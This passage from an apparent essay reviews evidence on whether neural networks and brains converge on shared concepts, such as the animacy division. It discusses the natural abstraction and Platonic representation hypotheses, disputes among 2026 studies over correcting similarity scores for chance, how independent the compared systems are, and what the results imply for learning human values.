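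Two systems can match well and still work differently inside. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small, unrepresentative group of units can produce similar readouts, and that standard measures cannot distinguish shared circuits from similar outputs. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept this, since the hypothesis is about concepts and different circuits could implement the same concept. Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its meaning entirely from its relations to other representations. On that view, matching dissimilarities would be enough for two systems to share a concept. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the match changes with the pictures, so a researcher who takes this view still has to say which pictures to use.

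### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Like the natural abstraction hypothesis, it attributes the agreement to the world. But it concerns the whole arrangement of a representation, not just which concepts a system has.

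Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If a picture of a lighthouse was near a picture of a pier, they checked whether the two captions were also near each other. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance (10 in 1,023). The overlap was higher, and it increased as the language models got better at predicting text.

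Whether a representation divides first into animals and things depends on its largest distances, but a list of ten nearest neighbours covers only the smallest ones. In 2026, several groups of researchers disagreed about whether networks also converge on the larger structure.

#### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. Measures that use all the distances tend to give higher scores to wider networks, which have more units in each layer, even when the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

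To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The calibrated score is

*s*_cal = max[(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

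Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities at once, much as RSA does. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. They therefore propose that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They describe their global result as a lack of evidence for convergence, not as proof against it.

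#### Four pairs of objects

Two systems can agree on which objects are nearest neighbours and still differ in their first division. To show this, we can extend the earlier example of the cat, horse, cup and van by adding an object of the same animacy and size for each, namely a rabbit, a cow, a bowl and a bus. As before, the squared distance between two objects is the number of features on which they differ, and each object has one feature of its own. System A also has three features for each animacy class and one for each size class, while System B has one for each animacy class and three for each size class.

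| Two objects | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| companions (cat, rabbit) | 2 | 2 |
| same class, different size (cat, horse) | 4 | 8 |
| same size, different class (cat, cup) | 8 | 4 |
| different class and size (cat, van) | 10 | 10 |

Each object's nearest neighbour is its companion in both systems, so their nearest neighbours overlap perfectly. But system A's cluster tree first splits animals from inanimate things, while system B's first splits small objects from large ones.

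Comparing the three nearest neighbours instead reveals the difference. The cat's are the rabbit, horse and cow in A, and the rabbit, cup and bowl in B. The overlap is one in three, lower than the three in seven expected by chance. Neighbour overlap can therefore reveal a different first division only if the neighbourhoods extend beyond the few objects most similar to each one. Ten neighbours out of 1,023 are probably too few.

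RSA would not settle the question either, since the two systems' dissimilarities have a rank correlation of 0.70 despite their different first divisions. The best evidence that monkeys and humans share a first division is the matching first split in their cluster trees, not the 0.49 correlation between their dissimilarity matrices.

#### Shared links with different lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Their local measure depended only on which items were neighbours, while their global measures also depended on how far apart the items were. The paper therefore uses a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It counts how many links two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length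 that connects all the items.

After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally increased with their size. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the models. At one setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 39%, the global score fell to 35% of its original value. As they made the test stricter, the increase with model size also faded. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

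The trees for the eight objects in systems A and B can share six of their seven links and still give different first divisions. The shared links are the four between companions, one from the cat to the horse and one from the cat to the cup. In A, the longest link is the one from the cat to the cup, and cutting it separates animals from things. In B, the longest is the one from the cat to the horse, and cutting it separates small objects from large ones. The first division therefore depends on the lengths of the links, and You and colleagues found the weakest agreement on those lengths.

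#### A dispute about the correction

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both results. They found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap between the trees mostly repeats the local result.

They also argue that the correction for chance can remove a real global trend. With CKA, some layers get higher scores by chance than others, depending on how many directions their activity varies in. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance scores set the threshold. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the uncorrected score does, larger models look less similar after calibration even though their uncorrected similarity has increased.

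| Family of language models | Trend in CKA with size | After calibrating the best score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trends are rank correlations, and those for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rest on only three model sizes each. When Shi and colleagues compared the models at a fixed depth, either the middle or the last layer, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". Such trends are also fragile. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, scaling the activity differently before the comparison changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

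The size of the test set matters too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of neighbours with up to a million pictures and captions, and found that the trend with language ability weakened. The overlap also fell sharply unless the number of neighbours grew with the set, which suggested that models share only coarse structure. Animacy would be an obvious candidate for such structure. But Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set, so the test becomes finer as the set grows. In their experiment, the typical overlap fell from 9% to under 1% as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, but stayed fairly stable when the neighbours were a fixed share of the set.

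If the distances in two systems are in the same order from smallest to largest, an algorithm that joins clusters by their closest members will give both systems the same cluster tree. Vision and language models do not seem to meet this condition. Shi and colleagues allowed any order-preserving stretching of one model's distances, and this typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit.

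#### The same attributes with different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this mixture of agreement and disagreement. In their model, each object has a few attributes, and a network represents the object by adding up a pattern for each attribute. Objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in any good network, but networks can give the attributes different weights, so larger distances may differ between networks. In support of this, they extracted such attributes from various networks and found that these often matched across networks better than the original representations did.

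Systems A and B both distinguish animals from things and small objects from large ones, but they give the two distinctions different weights. This helps the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires systems to have the same concepts but not to give them the same prominence. It also makes evidence about first divisions less relevant to the hypothesis than it seems. Two systems that both put animacy first may have the same concept, or they may just give similar weight to features that go with being an animal. And if only one of them puts animacy first, the other may still have the concept.

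The 2026 studies compared vision models with language models. They did not measure animacy or compare any network with a brain, so they do not undermine the cluster trees for monkeys and humans. But they do mean that even if networks generally tend to become more alike, we cannot assume that this tendency includes a common first division.

### How independent the systems are

Agreement between many systems is impressive only if they did not all get the division from the same place. If *n* systems have an average correlation of *r* because of influences they share, they provide about as much evidence as

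*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty networks count as about 1.9, and no number of additional networks could raise this above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for animacy, but the networks share several influences that could make it high.

One influence is how people take and select the photographs. They point cameras at what interests them, center it in the frame and stand close enough to show it clearly. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. Other people then collect the photographs by searching for named categories, which is why ImageNet has so many breeds of dog and STL-10 has a mix of animals and vehicles. Self-supervised training removes the labels, but the photographs still reflect all these choices.

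Language is another influence. CLIP, image generators that use its text encoder, and language models all learn from sentences written by people who already distinguish animals from things. When such a network makes the same distinction, it may have learned it from those sentences. If so, agreement among ten networks trained on the same captions is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten independent ones.

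The architecture of the networks seems to matter less. Untrained convolutional networks group pictures by category very poorly, so the architecture cannot produce the division without training. A match with visual cortex might still come partly from the architecture, because convolutional networks take one of their main ideas from recordings in V1. Transformers, which are less closely modelled on the cortex, could provide a further check.

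Two networks may agree partly because engineers train them in similar ways, and not only because they learn about the same world. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs, giving each network its own sample of data. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on distances or on neighbours, however much data they had. With small initial weights, or with a penalty on large weights, the networks agreed reliably once they had enough data. The pattern was less simple in realistic networks, which often agreed on neighbours without the penalty.

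A monkey's cortex did not develop from the photographs and captions used to train neural networks. But the anim brains studied are not fully independent of human ones. Monkeys and humans inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor. Dogs' higher visual areas probably evolved separately, but the dogs that researchers scanned live in human homes.

The most independent comparison would be between a brain and a network, neither of which has learned from human categories. O'Doherty and colleagues came close when they compared two-month-old infants with a network trained without labels, but the network still learned from photographs that people had collected, and the test used pictures that produce clear divisions in adults.

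### Structure in the world or shared inputs

An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that networks would learn to separate animals from things if structure in the world were responsible for the division, and an 80% chance if human choices of data were. Finding the division would then raise the odds in favour of the first explanation by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before, the first would now have a probability of 53%. Even many results that both explanations predict may do little to decide between them.

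Human choices of data can explain much of the convergence between networks. Photographs, captions and articles all record the world at a human scale, and people make them for other people. Networks with similar learning biases, such as a preference for simple solutions, should find similar patterns in them. On this view, networks converge on how people picture and describe their surroundings, and networks trained only on protein structures or maps of galaxies might converge on quite different concepts.

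A defender can reply that such a network would have no use for the concept of an animal, and that a network trained on every kind of data would acquire it. The first claim makes the hypothesis harder to test, because it can explain the absence of almost any concept. The second is reasonable, but all existing datasets together would still contain only what people had chosen to measure. Training networks on photographs that contain few animals would be a better test.

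The defender can also argue that human brains may have learned or evolved the distinction because animals really do differ from other things, in which case photographs taken by people pass on a structure that was already in the world. This may well be true, but the evidence for the structure would then come from human brains, and networks that learned from human data would add little to it.

The results from animals and infants are more useful here, because human photographs cannot explain them. But evolution may also explain these results. For any animal, other animals are potential food, predators, rivals or mates, so evolution may have given brains a special response to animals, even if a learner without these needs would have no reason to separate animals from things first. This explanation is compatible with Wentworth's hypothesis, which allows for a learner's needs, but it would make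 the division less informative about minds in general.

Only brains have needs, and only networks learned from human datasets, so neither factor explains why both arrived at the division. A single cause in the world would explain both cases, and it is simpler than two separate causes. This is probably the best argument from animacy for the hypothesis.

However, brains and networks should also draw roughly the same boundary if their divisions have one cause, but not necessarily if they have separate causes. The disagreement over cow-shaped mugs suggests that needs and training data each have some effect on where the boundary lies. Structure in the world could still explain the broad agreement on either side of it.

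That structure might also be something narrower than animacy. Having a face, being able to move and looking like an animal all separate typical animals from artefacts, and the evidence from visual cortex does not clearly favour animacy over these features. Animacy met the conditions for a natural latent for movement and reactions but not for body parts, so those conditions do not clearly favour it either.

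### From animals to values

Even if the evidence for convergence on animacy held up, it would cover only one concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about human concepts in general, and people who work on AI alignment care most about abstract ones, such as fairness, harm or what a person wants.

Animacy is a favorable test case for the hypothesis. Of the six properties in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, it had the best match between brains and networks. Researchers study it so often partly because the agreement is striking. A survey of concepts chosen without regard to how closely brains and networks agree on them would give a fairer estimate of the overall match.

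Animacy is also unusually easy to see, since an animal's curves and textures alone evoke much of the response in visual cortex. Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features can dominate comparisons between networks. RSA may therefore overestimate how much two systems agree if they share an easy feature, and fail to detect agreement about a hard one.

Values have no comparable appearance. A photograph of one person handing money to another could show a gift, a wage, the repayment of a debt or a bribe. Telling these apart requires knowledge of promises, intentions and consequences that the picture does not contain. In terms of natural latents, few parts of a transaction are enough to identify it as fair, whereas almost any part of a cat identifies it as an animal. An approximate natural latent might still exist across larger parts, such as whole episodes in a long relationship, but results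 from photographs cannot show this.

Text is a more promising source of agreement about values, because people write about them constantly. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers, agree more about frequent words than about rare ones. The noise in their representations seemed to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the noise. Models may therefore represent common words like "fair" and "wrong" consistently, but should represent rarer ethical concepts less consistently.

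Agreement that comes from text would not confirm the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the models would have learned the concepts from people. Such inherited concepts could be just as useful for alignment, but they might be lost if developers changed how they train AI systems. A system that learned mainly from simulations or from its own experience might not have them, whereas it should if the structure of the world leads every capable learner to human concepts.

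Unusual cases also matter more for values than in an experiment on vision. The responses of cortex and networks match for cows and for ordinary mugs, and it matters little that they differ for a mug shaped like a cow. But a system that acts on a concept can make unusual cases common. If its task were to fill a meadow with animals, and its concept depended on appearance as the response of human visual cortex does, realistic statues would meet the goal. A concept of human welfare that matched ours in every familiar situation could fail in the same way, and testing it on typical examples would not reveal the problem.
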